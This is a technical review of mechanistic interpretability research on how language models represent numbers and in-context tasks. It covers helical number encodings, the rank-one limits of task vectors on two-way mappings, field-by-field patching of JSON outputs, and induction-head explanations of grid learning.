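Patching 17 of the 448 heads at the last token restored 80% of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark rounded this up to 20 heads, which restored 83.9%. Of these, 11 mainly carried *a* and *b*, five mainly wrote the sum to the output, and four did some of both. The 20 heads make up 4.5% of the total, compared with 0.3% for the three heads in Llama. This comparison is rough because the measures differ and a model has to move two numbers in ordinary addition, while the three Llama heads supply only *k*.

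The percentages also leave out most of the computation, because they compare the chosen heads with all heads, not with the whole model. MLPs affected the answer more than attention heads did, so a search limited to heads would find the inputs to the sum but miss most of the addition. Reaching 95% of the effect of patching all 28 MLPs required patching 11 of them. The computation within the MLPs is still concentrated, since about 1% of the model's neurons were enough for it to solve 80% of the problems.

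Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the exact operation the MLPs use to combine the two helices. The helix for the sum also explained less of what happens in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and Llama3.1-8B may also use other methods. The Llama model that Hu and colleagues studied therefore may not add *k* to the query in the same way as GPT-J.

### Why a number might need a curve

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's early representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 lie very close to a straight line, with a fitted line explaining 99.7% of the variation. But when they added numbers using their positions on the line, they got the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

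A rough calculation shows why. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 28.9. If the line misses 0.3% of the variance, the typical error in a number's position is

√0.003 × 28.9 ≈ 1.6.

An error of more than 0.5 turns a whole number into its neighbour, and adding two numbers combines their errors. On a circle with a period of 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, so a small error is much less likely to change the number. 14 and 24 share a point on the circle, but a rough measure of size is enough to tell them apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this to the decimal system, in which each digit only has to be read to the nearest of ten values.

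This may also explain why the line in the small model turned into a helix. Position along a line could separate constants that were three apart, but it may not have been enough when they were one apart. Placing odd and even constants on separate arcs would help distinguish neighbours. The model was also less accurate with the closer spacing, so the helix could instead reflect incomplete learning. Training models on the same number of constants with different spacing would help distinguish between these explanations.

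Models can also represent other ordered quantities along curves, including shifts between months and the number of characters in a line of text. A line that explains most of the variance is therefore weak evidence that a model represents a number in one dimension. In GPT-J, leaving out the 0.3% of variance that the line misses is enough to make the model get most sums wrong.

### Dimensions and latent parameters

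In all these tasks the number of latent parameters is known, so it can be compared with the number of dimensions.

| Task and model | Latent parameters | Dimensions | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–16 constants, small model | 1 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 32 constants, small model | 1 | 3 | 96.1% |
| 30 constants, Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1 | 6 in each head | 97% |
| Radius of a circle, small model | 1 | 2 | 93.7–97.1% |
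| Sides of a rectangle, small model | 2 | 2 | 92.0% |

A single parameter takes up between one and six dimensions, and a rectangle with two parameters needs no more dimensions than a circle with one. This is partly because there are two ways to count dimensions. A curve is itself one-dimensional, however much it bends, because one number specifies a position along it. But the smallest flat subspace that contains the curve may have many more dimensions. A circle needs two and a coiled spring needs three. The subspace claim is about this larger number, which depends on the curve's shape as well as the number of parameters.

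The small model with 32 constants and Llama with 30 are the most directly comparable. The number of constants and the spacing are almost the same, but Llama uses twice as many dimensions in each head, probably because it reuses a representation of numbers that it learned from ordinary text, where decimal digits matter. The small model was never trained on digits, so its training gave no advantage to waves with periods of 5 and 10. If so, the dimension of a latent variable depends partly on what a model learned before it was given the task, and estimates from small models trained from scratch may be too low.

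Six dimensions are few compared with Llama's 4,096, but how that figure grows with the number of constants matters more for the conjecture. If a model encodes each digit separately, ten times as many constants might require only a few more dimensions. None of these experiments tested a wide enough range of constants to show this. Hu and colleagues stopped at 30, and their findings may not extend to much larger numbers, because GPT-J's representations change abruptly at 100, where numbers gain a third digit.

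The result may also depend on the kind of calculation. In GPT-J, the helix captured addition and subtraction better than the same number of principal components did, but it did worse on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. The last three tasks seem to use features of the number that the helix leaves out.

There is less evidence on tasks with several parameters. The rectangle is the only shape here with two continuous parameters, and a model can read both almost directly from the coordinates of its points. A rule such as "multiply by 3, then add 14" would be a harder test, because no single example determines either constant. It could show whether a pretrained model stores the two constants separately or stores each combination as a single item.

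## Two-way mappings that one task vector cannot carry

Every rule so far has worked in one direction, such as from a country to its capital or from a number to a larger one. In "a, A. B, b. c, C. D," the rule runs both ways: lowercase letters become uppercase and uppercase letters become lowercase. Given ten examples like these, Llama 7B answers correctly every time. When a task vector replaces the examples, accuracy is 55%, because the model usually produces the right letter but gets the case right only about half the time.

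Dong, Jiang and colleagues predicted this failure in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They argue that an inserted task vector acts like a single example, formed from a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt. A single example can't convey a mapping that runs in both directions, whatever weights the model uses.

### Why a blended example loses the rule

The argument starts from transformers with linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. Each example is a pair of vectors, *x* and *y*, related by *y* = *Wx*, and the model has to infer the matrix *W*. It can do this by comparing the query with each *x* and adding up the *y*s in proportion to how well they match. Leaving aside constant factors, its estimate of *W* from *n* examples is

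*y*₁*x*₁ᵀ + *y*₂*x*₂ᵀ + … + *yₙxₙ*ᵀ = *YX*ᵀ,

where the columns of *X* and *Y* are the inputs and outputs. Each term on the left is a matrix that turns every input into some multiple of one *y*. Such a matrix has rank one, which means that all its outputs lie on a single line. Adding several terms together can give a matrix of higher rank.

A task vector supplies only one pair. Its input is a weighted sum of the original inputs, *X*β, and its output is the same weighted sum of the original outputs, *Y*β, where β is the list of weights. The estimate is then

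(*Y*β)(*X*β)ᵀ,

which has rank one even if a hundred examples went into the blend.

Consider a rule that swaps (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a prompt that shows one example in each direction. The full estimate *YX*ᵀ is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which performs the swap exactly. If a task vector weights the examples equally, with β = (1/2, 1/2), the blended input and the blended output are both (1/2, 1/2). The resulting estimate is a matrix whose entries are all 1/4. It maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1/4, 1/4), so it cannot perform the swap.

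Other weights don't help. With β = (1, 0), the estimate sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) correctly but sends (0, 1) to zero. More generally, all outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line. If the matrix sends *x* to *y* and *y* back to *x*, both are on that line, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying the matrix twice multiplies *x* by *c*² and has to return *x*, so *c* is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore carry out a two-way mapping only if the mapping copies or negates its input.

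Dong and colleagues also trained small linear transformers and found that an inserted task vector performed about as well as one ordinary example. They tested only rank-one rules, so the result doesn't show how well a task vector works for rules of higher rank.

### Two-way tasks in Llama

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction in pretrained models by combining familiar one-way tasks with their inverses into "bijection tasks." The table compares Llama 7B's accuracy when given ten examples with its accuracy when given a task vector.

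| Task | One way: examples | One way: vector | Two ways: examples | Two ways: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and capital letters | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| English and Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Present and past tense | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
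| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

Across all eight bijection tasks, including two not in the table, accuracy averaged 69% from examples and 42% from the vector. For the same tasks in the forward direction only, the averages were 91% and 86%, so using the vector lowers accuracy much more when the mapping runs both ways. But accuracy from examples is also lower on most two-way tasks. For present and past tense, it fell from 98% to 52%, a drop unrelated to task vectors. The letters show the vector's limitation most clearly because accuracy from examples doesn't fall at all.

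The theory allows two exceptions, copying and antonyms, and treats antonyms as negation. This explanation fits well, but it requires "happy" and "sad" to be roughly opposite vectors, which is a strong assumption about a real model. One task vector may instead work for antonyms because the same relation, "give the opposite", applies in both directions, so the model doesn't need to track which word came first.

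### Selecting a mapping and supplying one

Hendel and colleagues found that single vectors induce the task of naming a country's capital very well. Taken literally, the rank-one limit would rule out much more than two-way tasks, including this one. A rank-one matrix sends France and Japan to points on the same line, so it couldn't produce both Paris and Tokyo. But a pretrained model already has the pairs of countries and capitals in its weights, so the vector only has to select that mapping. In the linear model, each prompt has a new matrix *W*, so the vector has to supply the mapping itself.

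*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* supports this account, reporting that a small transformer learned to encode which task a prompt contains at the same time as it learned to decode that information. A vector that selects a task is useful only if the model has also learned to decode it.

Rules that a model can't look up are a harder case. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning*, asked LLaMA-7B to label strings of letters "1" if they were longer than five characters and "0" otherwise. No single example shows where the boundary lies. For strings of a's and b's, accuracy was 78% from examples but at most 61% from one inserted vector, where guessing would give 50%. Zheng and colleagues then copied the states from the answer positions of a normal prompt, one for each example,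 into a prompt with random labels, which raised accuracy to 66%.

These differences are modest, and in another task, judging whether a digit was 5 or more, a single averaged vector did slightly better than the separate ones (62% against 60%). The published version, *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026), keeps the main conclusion that each example forms its own local vector, and that these vectors converge into one global vector in later layers in some tasks, but not in categorisation tasks.

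If task vectors select stored mappings, they probably fail on the letters, which Llama can surely map in both directions, because the right mapping depends on the query. With the full prompt, the model can use the query's case to select a direction. A task vector comes from a prompt that ends in a different query. If that query was "k", the vector may encode "capitalise", and inserting it after "D" would then produce "D" again. The vector would be right about half the time, as observed. If this explanation is correct, accuracy should be high when the two queries run in the same direction and low when they don't. Dong and colleagues don't report the two cases separately, so their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a vector that truly blends both directions.

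### More vectors, or better ones

If one vector acts like one example, several vectors should convey more of the rule. Dong and colleagues tested this on prompts with a few examples by inserting a separate task vector at the arrow in each example, as well as at the final arrow. Accuracy on two-way tasks rose only slightly. In Llama 13B with four examples, it was 67.2% with no vector, 70.4% with one at the final arrow and 72.5% with all five. In Pythia 12B, the corresponding figures were 57.9%, 59.4% and 60.3%.

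They attribute the small gains to the dominance of the final arrow, the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. Another possible reason is that the inserted vectors, which all came from prompts for the same two-way task, repeated much the same blend. In the swapping example, two vectors that both use the weights (1/2, 1/2) add up to a matrix of halves, which still has rank one. Two vectors recover the swap only if they weight the examples differently, with weights such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Inserting one vector for each direction would be a better test.

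A task vector may also fail because of how it was extracted. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) kept the model's weights fixed and trained a vector directly to make the right answers as likely as possible. Across three word tasks and four classification tasks, a trained vector in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached 83% accuracy, compared with about 38% for vectors extracted from the model's activations. So when an extracted vector performs poorly, a different single vector might still work.

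They didn't test two-way mappings. The rank-one proof wouldn't rule out success on them, because it applies to linear attention, and the later layers of a real model could process the same vector differently depending on the query. However, success would only show that a vector can make the model perform these mappings, since training could find a vector that the model never forms when it reads examples.

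Another option is to let the intervention depend on the query. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact identity. With examples in the prompt, the output of any attention head is

*u* = *wu*′ + *b*,

where *u*′ is what the head would output if it couldn't attend to the examples, *w* is the share of its attention that stays outside them, and *b* is what it copies from them. An ordinary function vector keeps only something like *b*. Xiong and colleagues averaged both *w* and *b* over several prompts, then applied them to prompts without examples. Because *w* multiplies the head's current output, the result changes with the query even though the stored numbers don't.

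The method helped most where fixed vectors did badly. On reversing a sequence, Llama-3.1-8B reached 48% accuracy with examples, 6% with a task vector and 52% with the new method. But the new method also intervenes at many more positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the query. In Qwen3-4B, restricting the method to the fixed wording of the prompt cut accuracy on reversal from 39% to 8%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from where the method intervenes. Outputs with several parts also pose separate difficulties. Case-swapping would isolate the effect of the query better because its answers are single letters, but Xiong and colleagues didn't include it in their eight tasks.

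Dong and colleagues may have renamed their conjecture because it is uncertain how a task vector forms. In June 2025 they called it the Linear Combination Conjecture. In the ICLR 2026 version they call it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and describe the single example as "distilled" from the originals. The new wording does not imply a weighted sum, but it keeps the comparison with a single example, and the rank-one limit depends only on that comparison.

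### Regression in models trained from scratch

In linear regression, a model can't select a stored answer, because the rule changes from prompt to prompt. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on this task. Each input was a list of six numbers, and each output was their weighted sum, with the six weights as the latent variable. To test for a task vector, they copied the state at an example's answer into a placeholder before the query in a prompt with no examples.

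This worked fairly well in a three-layer model. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, though the full prompt did better. The best layer to copy from was nearly always the second. In models with four or more layers, no single layer was clearly the best to copy from. Some of these models formed a usable vector after about four examples, but it faded as more examples followed. In an eight-layer model, the copied state was hardly better than guessing.

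Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that deeper models have enough capacity to work out the answer from the examples in one pass, without relying on an earlier estimate of the weights. Depth can't be the whole explanation, though, because a six-layer model trained to predict the sine of the weighted sum did form a task vector, usually in its third layer.

They then added a training penalty, on top of the usual one for wrong predictions, for errors the model made when it had only the query and a vector copied from a chosen layer. When that layer was a middle or late one, eight-layer models trained this way did nearly as well from the vector as from the full prompt. Their accuracy from full prompts was about the same as with ordinary training, and they did better on some unfamiliar prompts, such as ones in which the rule changed partway through. A deep transformer can therefore hold this task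 in one place, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for doing so.

### One vector and one subspace

The failure of a single vector doesn't rule out a subspace of a few dimensions, which contains many vectors. Suppose Llama's state contains a vector *p* when the query should be capitalised and a vector *q* when it should be made lowercase. No fixed vector can work for both cases, and the average of *p* and *q* may work for neither. Yet *p* and *q* lie in a plane and differ along only one dimension. The results on two-way tasks count against a task representation that is the same for every query, but they are compatible with a very low-dimensional subspace in which the state varies with the query.

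The rank of a rule and the dimension of the subspace that represents it are also different quantities. Swapping (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires a matrix of rank two, but one dimension is enough to record whether the current task is to swap or to copy. The weighted sum in the regression task has a single output, so it has rank one, but recording its six weights linearly takes six dimensions. The rank-one limit therefore can't explain why the task vector disappeared in deeper models.

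That disappearance is the more serious problem for the subspace claim. Yang, Lin and colleagues copied the whole state at one position and layer, so if the copy failed to convey the task, a smaller part of the same state would probably have failed too. The weights could still occupy a few dimensions at each of several layers or positions. Testing this would require copying from all those places at once.

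For two-way tasks, patching between prompts with different queries, as suggested for the 34 factual relations, could show whether a candidate subspace holds the direction of the rule or the answer. In a case-swapping task, the subspace could be copied from a prompt that ends in "k" into one that ends in "D". The model should then output "D" if the subspace holds the direction (lowercase to uppercase) and "K" if it holds the answer.

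## Structured outputs that need several task vectors

One vector fails at case-swapping because the right rule depends on the query. In many everyday tasks, the rule also changes partway through the answer. For example, a model labeling parts of speech has to copy a word, name its type, copy the next word, and so on. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested single task vectors on 3,096 tasks, the widest such test so far.

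### One vector on 3,096 tasks

Tikhonov and colleagues started from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers produced with an OpenAI model. They used a second language model to discard every instruction that couldn't support at least 30 different examples with checkable answers, such as "What is the largest city on this continent?", which has too few continents to draw on. Language models then wrote at least 30 input-output pairs for each remaining instruction.

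The prompts contained only such pairs, so the model had to infer the instruction. To get each vector, Tikhonov and colleagues gave the model six complete pairs and a dummy query, then extracted the vector at the arrow after the dummy query, as Hendel and colleagues had done. They then inserted it at the arrow after a new input, with no examples in the prompt, and repeated this ten times per task.

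Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so a language model gave each output separate scores from 0 to 10 for format and correctness. On a sample of 50 outputs, its scores agreed closely with those of one human. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.87 for format and 0.85 for correctness.

The vectors worked best from a middle layer, the 15th of 32 in Llama-3-8B and the 24th of 36 in Qwen-3-8B. They helped on average, but much less than examples did. Even at the best layer, Llama's average correctness score was below 3. Results varied widely between tasks, as these outputs from Llama illustrate.

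| Task | Input | Output with examples | Output with one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into French | A sentence about a novel | A correct translation | A correct translation, worded slightly differently |
| Classify a topic | "World Cup football results" | "Sports" | "Sports" |
| Group items by type | "Banana, Pen, Shark" | "Banana: Fruit, Pen: Writing Instrument, Shark: Animal" | The three items, repeated in different orders |
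| Label parts of speech | "We love to travel in the summer." | Each word followed by a label | The sentence, unchanged |

The translation shows that a long answer isn't a problem in itself. Once the model has written a few words of French, those words also prompt it to continue in French, so the vector may only need to start the task. The two failed outputs begin correctly, with "Banana" and "We", but the model never switches from copying to labelling. It also copied these inputs without a vector, so the vector may have contributed nothing.

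In Qwen, the vectors succeeded on single-step changes, such as turning a statement into a question, and failed on tasks such as sorting a list or classifying several items. Tikhonov and colleagues identified these groups from a plot of how much the vector improved performance on each task and how far that performance still was from the level reached with examples. They don't report how many tasks each group contains, so we can't tell how much more often the vectors fail on compound tasks.

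Format marks were consistently higher than correctness marks. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model may encode the need to choose a category but not what the categories mean. This would fit Yang, Cho and Inoue's finding that some heads handle the available labels and others handle the choice between them. But the marking rules also favour this result, because even a wrong category earns a high format mark.

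### Writing a JSON object field by field

A vector could fail because it contains the whole task but in a noisy form, or because part of the task is somewhere else. To find out which, Tikhonov and colleagues built a compound task whose parts are easy to separate. The model reads a description of a car and has to summarise it in JSON, a text format that stores information in named fields. For a gray Mercedes in Vancouver, the right output is

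`{"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}`

The fields always come in this order. The experiment used layer 15 of Llama-3-8B and worked as follows:

1. Run a prompt with seven worked examples. Store the state at every token of the last example's JSON object, which in the published illustration describes a green car in Berlin.
2. Give the model the description of the gray Mercedes without any examples.
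3. At each token of the new JSON object, replace the model's state with one of the stored states, and record which token it predicts next. Repeat this for every stored state.

Each part of the output needed its own state. The state from the opening bracket made the model write "color", and the state from the comma after the colour made it write "city". After `"color":`, only the state from the corresponding place in the example produced "gray". The state from the arrow, where researchers normally extract a task vector, didn't produce the right token at any of the 16 steps.

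The stored state came from an example about a green car, but it made the model write "gray". The state must have held something like "give the car's colour", which later layers could apply to the new description, because a stored answer would have produced "green". The study of 34 factual relations lacked this kind of patch between different queries. The field names are weaker evidence, because the word "color" comes next in both objects and the stored state could have contained that word.

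Tikhonov and colleagues then measured the average probability of the right token over 100 pairs of prompts.

| Token to produce | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
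| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector barely changed the probabilities, while the matching vectors raised all of them substantially. The model already did fairly well on the city and the car's model without a vector, probably because the earlier part of the object showed the pattern.

These probabilities seem to have been measured with the correct preceding text already in place at each step. A model that gives "city" a probability of 0.00 would hardly ever reach the value of that field by itself. The experiment therefore tests each step separately, and small failures would add up if the model generated the whole output. Multiplying the six probabilities in the last column gives about 0.12, a rough estimate of how often the model would get all six tokens right in a row. Tikhonov and colleagues don't report the probabilities with the full examples in the prompt, so it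 is unclear how much of the examples' effect the vectors restore.

The evidence is also narrow. The first version of Tikhonov and colleagues' study, released in May 2025, covered only Llama. The published version extends the 3,096-task test to Qwen, but it still reports the JSON experiment only for layer 15 and includes no other kind of structured output.

### Task information that appears just in time

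Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in three Gemma 3 and three Qwen3 models on tasks that required answers of several words. Some tasks applied one rule throughout, such as giving the antonyms of three words or reversing a list. Others mixed rules, such as answering "upper, Greece, artists" with "lower, Athens, artistes" (an antonym, a capital and a French translation).

In several of the tasks with one rule, a task vector inserted at the colon just before the answer helped the model produce the later words as well as the first. In the mixed tasks, it helped with only the first word. The difficulty therefore seems to come from changing the rule rather than from giving several answers.

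In the mixed tasks, Li and colleagues also patched the commas between the answers, a control that Tikhonov and colleagues ran only in their single illustration. A vector taken from the colon might fail later in the answer because it lacks the later rules, or because its effect fades with distance. When Li and colleagues inserted the colon vector at the comma right before the next answer, accuracy on that answer was at most 0.4%, so distance can't explain the failure. With a vector from the matching comma in a prompt with examples, accuracy rose to 30–46% in the Gemma models and 20–29% in the Qwen models.

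The matching vector had almost no effect on answers after the next one, and accuracy on those never exceeded 1.6%. Even on the next answer, it did worse than a vector for that task alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the colon and the comma each hold part of what the model needs.

However, a simple classifier could identify the task from the model's state at almost every formatting token, such as the "Q" and "A" that mark questions and answers, but patching most of these tokens had little or no effect on the output. So information about the task is present nearly everywhere in the prompt, but it takes a form that can trigger the task only just before it is used. A monitor might therefore be able to identify the task early, but steering the model might require a new intervention whenever the rule changes.

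A transformer's attention heads can attend to the examples at each new token, so the model doesn't have to pack the whole task into one vector at the start. It can retrieve each rule when it reaches the relevant part of the answer.

This information may also be spread over the examples before the model gathers it, even when the answer is only a word or two. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tried to switch Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from one task to another by patching its states on five-example prompts. Replacing the state at the last token of the examples or at the first token of the query never worked at any of the 28 layers. When they replaced the states at all the examples' output tokens in layer 8, the model switched from repeating a word to capitalising it 94% of the time.

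That was one of the most successful pairs of tasks. The average over 56 pairs was only 16.7%, and the switch failed when the outputs had different formats. For example, patching couldn't switch the model between capitalising a word with and without a full stop after it. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the states encode templates for the output instead of abstract tasks. They also claim that single positions fail in general, but they don't report results for the last token before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues inserted their vectors successfully. Probably the two results describe different stages, and the examples hold the information separately until the final token combines it.

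### Training a vector for longer answers

Yang and colleagues found that trained vectors did much better than extracted ones on short answers. They also trained a vector for free-form answers to questions that offered a short-sighted choice and one with long-term rewards. They trained it to make the model favour the short-sighted choice. A language model rated the answers on a ten-point scale, and the trained vector scored higher than both extracted vectors and examples in the prompt.

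Like the French translation, this shows that one vector can influence a long answer. But favouring the short-sighted choice is a single tendency that can apply throughout the answer, whereas a JSON object requires a different action at each step. Yang and colleagues didn't test a task like that.

They did train separate vectors for several positions, but at the end of the prompt instead of within the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, using trained vectors at the last five tokens raised average accuracy on short answers by about three percentage points, whereas using extracted task vectors there lowered it by about 20. Using more vectors therefore doesn't help by itself. In the JSON experiment, the stored states helped when they came from the matching place in the output.

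A model could also compute the vector it needs from its current state. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) fitted a matrix that takes the model's state on a prompt without examples and predicts how examples would change that state. This improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task-vector methods across eight classification benchmarks and five models. In a JSON object, such a matrix could supply one vector after "color" and another after "city". But a full matrix for a model with 4,096 dimensions has nearly 17 million entries, so a good result wouldn't show that the task has a compact representation.

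### Adding vectors to form compound tasks

If each part of a task has its own vector, adding the vectors might produce the whole task. Todd and colleagues tried this with mixed success. Yang and colleagues used trained vectors, adding one for translating English into French to one for turning masculine words into feminine ones. With the sum, the model turned "actor" into "actrice", and it was much more accurate on such words than when it was given examples.

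Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, tested addition more systematically in models that accept images as well as text. Their tasks combined attributes of objects, such as colour and size. For each combination, they extracted one vector from examples of the compound task and compared it with the sum of the vectors for the separate attributes. The images came from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and GQA, a dataset of photographs. The table gives averages over the pairs of attributes they tested.

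| Model | Images | Three examples | Compound vector | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B | CLEVR | 74% | 69% | 67% |
| IDEFICS-8B | GQA | 71% | 62% | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLEVR | 69% | 42% | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | 68% | 61% | 65% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | CLEVR | 56% | 64% | 21% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | GQA | 66% | 63% | 60% |

In IDEFICS, the sum worked about as well as the compound vector, while sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors averaged only 39% on CLEVR. The sum also worked for some combinations of three attributes. It reached 96% for colour, size and material, compared with 86% for the compound vector, but only 52% for shape, colour and position, where the compound vector reached 77%.

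The CLEVR results for the other two models don't support Shi and colleagues' general conclusion that task vectors in these models combine by addition. Qwen2-VL is the clearest exception, because it had a working vector for the compound task that the sum failed to reproduce. The results also depend on the number of examples. In Qwen2-VL, the sum for shape and colour reached 50% with two examples and 18% with three.

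Even where addition works, it doesn't solve the problem of structured outputs. Shi and colleagues limited answers to two tokens, so the parts had to combine almost at once. In a JSON object, they have to take effect in order. If *a* is a vector for "give the colour" and *b* is one for "give the city", then

*a* + *b* = *b* + *a*,

so the sum can't specify which comes first. The model would have to get the order from somewhere else, such as the examples or the text it has already written, or the vectors would have to encode their place in the sequence as well as the action.

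### Few positions, few dimensions or few heads?

In the JSON experiment, each part of the task fits in the state at one position in one layer. The number of such states should grow with the number of parts, since every field needs one state for its name and one for its value. This linear growth would only slightly weaken the conjecture, but none of these studies tested structured answers with more than three different parts.

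But a single state isn't necessarily low-dimensional. Tikhonov and colleagues patched all 4,096 dimensions, so their experiment doesn't show whether a small part of the state would have been enough. The averages for six roles can differ along at most five dimensions, but each stored state also contains details of a particular car and its place in the text.

Li and colleagues have indirect evidence about how many dimensions hold task information, from one layer of Gemma 3 27B. They trained classifiers to identify tasks at positions where patching doesn't work, then applied them to the vectors at the colon, where it does. The classifiers identified simple tasks and most mixed tasks almost perfectly, even with only the 20 directions along which the vectors varied most. For tasks that select from or rearrange a list, this restriction reduced accuracy from about 75% to 35%. Information about list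 operations therefore seems to lie outside those 20 directions more often. But the classifiers rely on whatever distinguishes the tasks, which may not be what makes the model perform them.

There is even less evidence about heads. In the Qwen3 models, Li and colleagues also inserted function vectors at the colon, built from 16 heads in the smallest model and 64 in the largest. These vectors, too, tended to carry only the first part of a mixed task. The researchers chose the heads separately for each task and don't report which heads supply the information at the commas. A few heads could be enough even for very long outputs if the same ones retrieve every rule in turn, but if each rule needs its own heads, the total will grow with the number of rules.

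The results are strong evidence against the idea that a single vector holds a whole structured task from the start, but they are compatible with a compact representation of each part when the model uses it. The conjecture therefore has to allow the representation to change as the model writes.

Dividing a task by its output doesn't always make it manageable, though. Li and colleagues tested models on counting the colours in a list, so that "snake, gold, indigo" gives "two". The answer is a single word, but in all three Gemma models, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. They suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, and that restoring the process may require changes at several layers. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a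 method that inserts a different vector at every layer, each a weighted sum of that layer's attention heads. Its language tests used simple tasks such as antonyms, so it is unclear whether the method would work for counting.

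## A graph learned from the prompt: is the geometry used?

The pretrained models in earlier sections could usually draw on something from their training, such as the capitals of countries or the digits of numbers. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models a structure that existed only in the prompt. They placed 16 common, unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. The prompt was a long random walk on this grid, with each word a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. The model saw only a string of words, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane", with no mention of the grid.

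As the string grew, Llama-3.1-8B became better at continuing it with a valid neighbour, and a two-dimensional plot of its internal representations of the words came to look like the grid. Simple copying could produce both results, so they don't establish that the model built a map and used it. If it did, that would be strong evidence for the subspace claim on an entirely new structure.

### Words on a grid

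Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gives to valid next words. If the neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy at that point is 0.8. A word on the grid has three neighbours on average, so guessing randomly among the 16 words would score 3/16, or about 19%.

To draw the plot, they averaged the residual stream at layer 26 over each word's occurrences among the last 50 words of the prompt, then applied principal component analysis to the 16 averages. Because such plots can mislead, they also computed the Dirichlet energy,

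sum of |*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*|² over all pairs of neighbouring words *i* and *j*,

where *hᵢ* is the average vector for word *i*. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply, so Park and colleagues inferred that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. They found similar patterns for rings and hexagonal grids, and in four other Llama and Gemma models.

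In one variation, they arranged the days of the week in a shuffled order around a ring. The first two principal components still showed the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model still followed the new order when given enough text, so the directions along which representations vary most may not be the ones that matter for the task.

To test whether Llama was copying, Park and colleagues compared it with an idealised copier that answers perfectly once it has seen the current word once or twice before. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which didn't match the copier's curve. But this rules out only perfect copying, because real attention heads may need many repetitions before they copy reliably.

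### How copying can draw a grid

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) reproduced the grid results with walks of 1,400 words, the length Park and colleagues used. Accuracy reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words. Arditi argues that induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed into them are enough to explain this. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two must be neighbours, so repeating that step is always valid and the model doesn't need a map of the grid.

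The same heads could also produce the plot. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the current word's vector, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaging the vectors from many occurrences of "apple" therefore gives a mixture of "apple" and all its neighbours.

A 2 by 2 grid shows why this matters. Put "apple" and "bird" in the top row, with "egg" below "apple" and "car" below "bird". Suppose the four words start as vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Every pair is then the same distance apart, √2 or about 1.41, and nothing in the vectors reflects the grid. Now add to each word the average of its two neighbours:

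| Word | Share of "apple" | Share of "bird" | Share of "car" | Share of "egg" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| bird | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| car | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| egg | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The neighbours "apple" and "bird" now differ by (½, −½, −½, ½), so they are 1 apart. "Apple" and "car", at opposite corners, differ by (1, 0, −1, 0) and are still 1.41 apart. Four points with sides of 1 and diagonals of 1.41 form a square, so the vectors now reproduce the grid exactly, although no step used a word's position.

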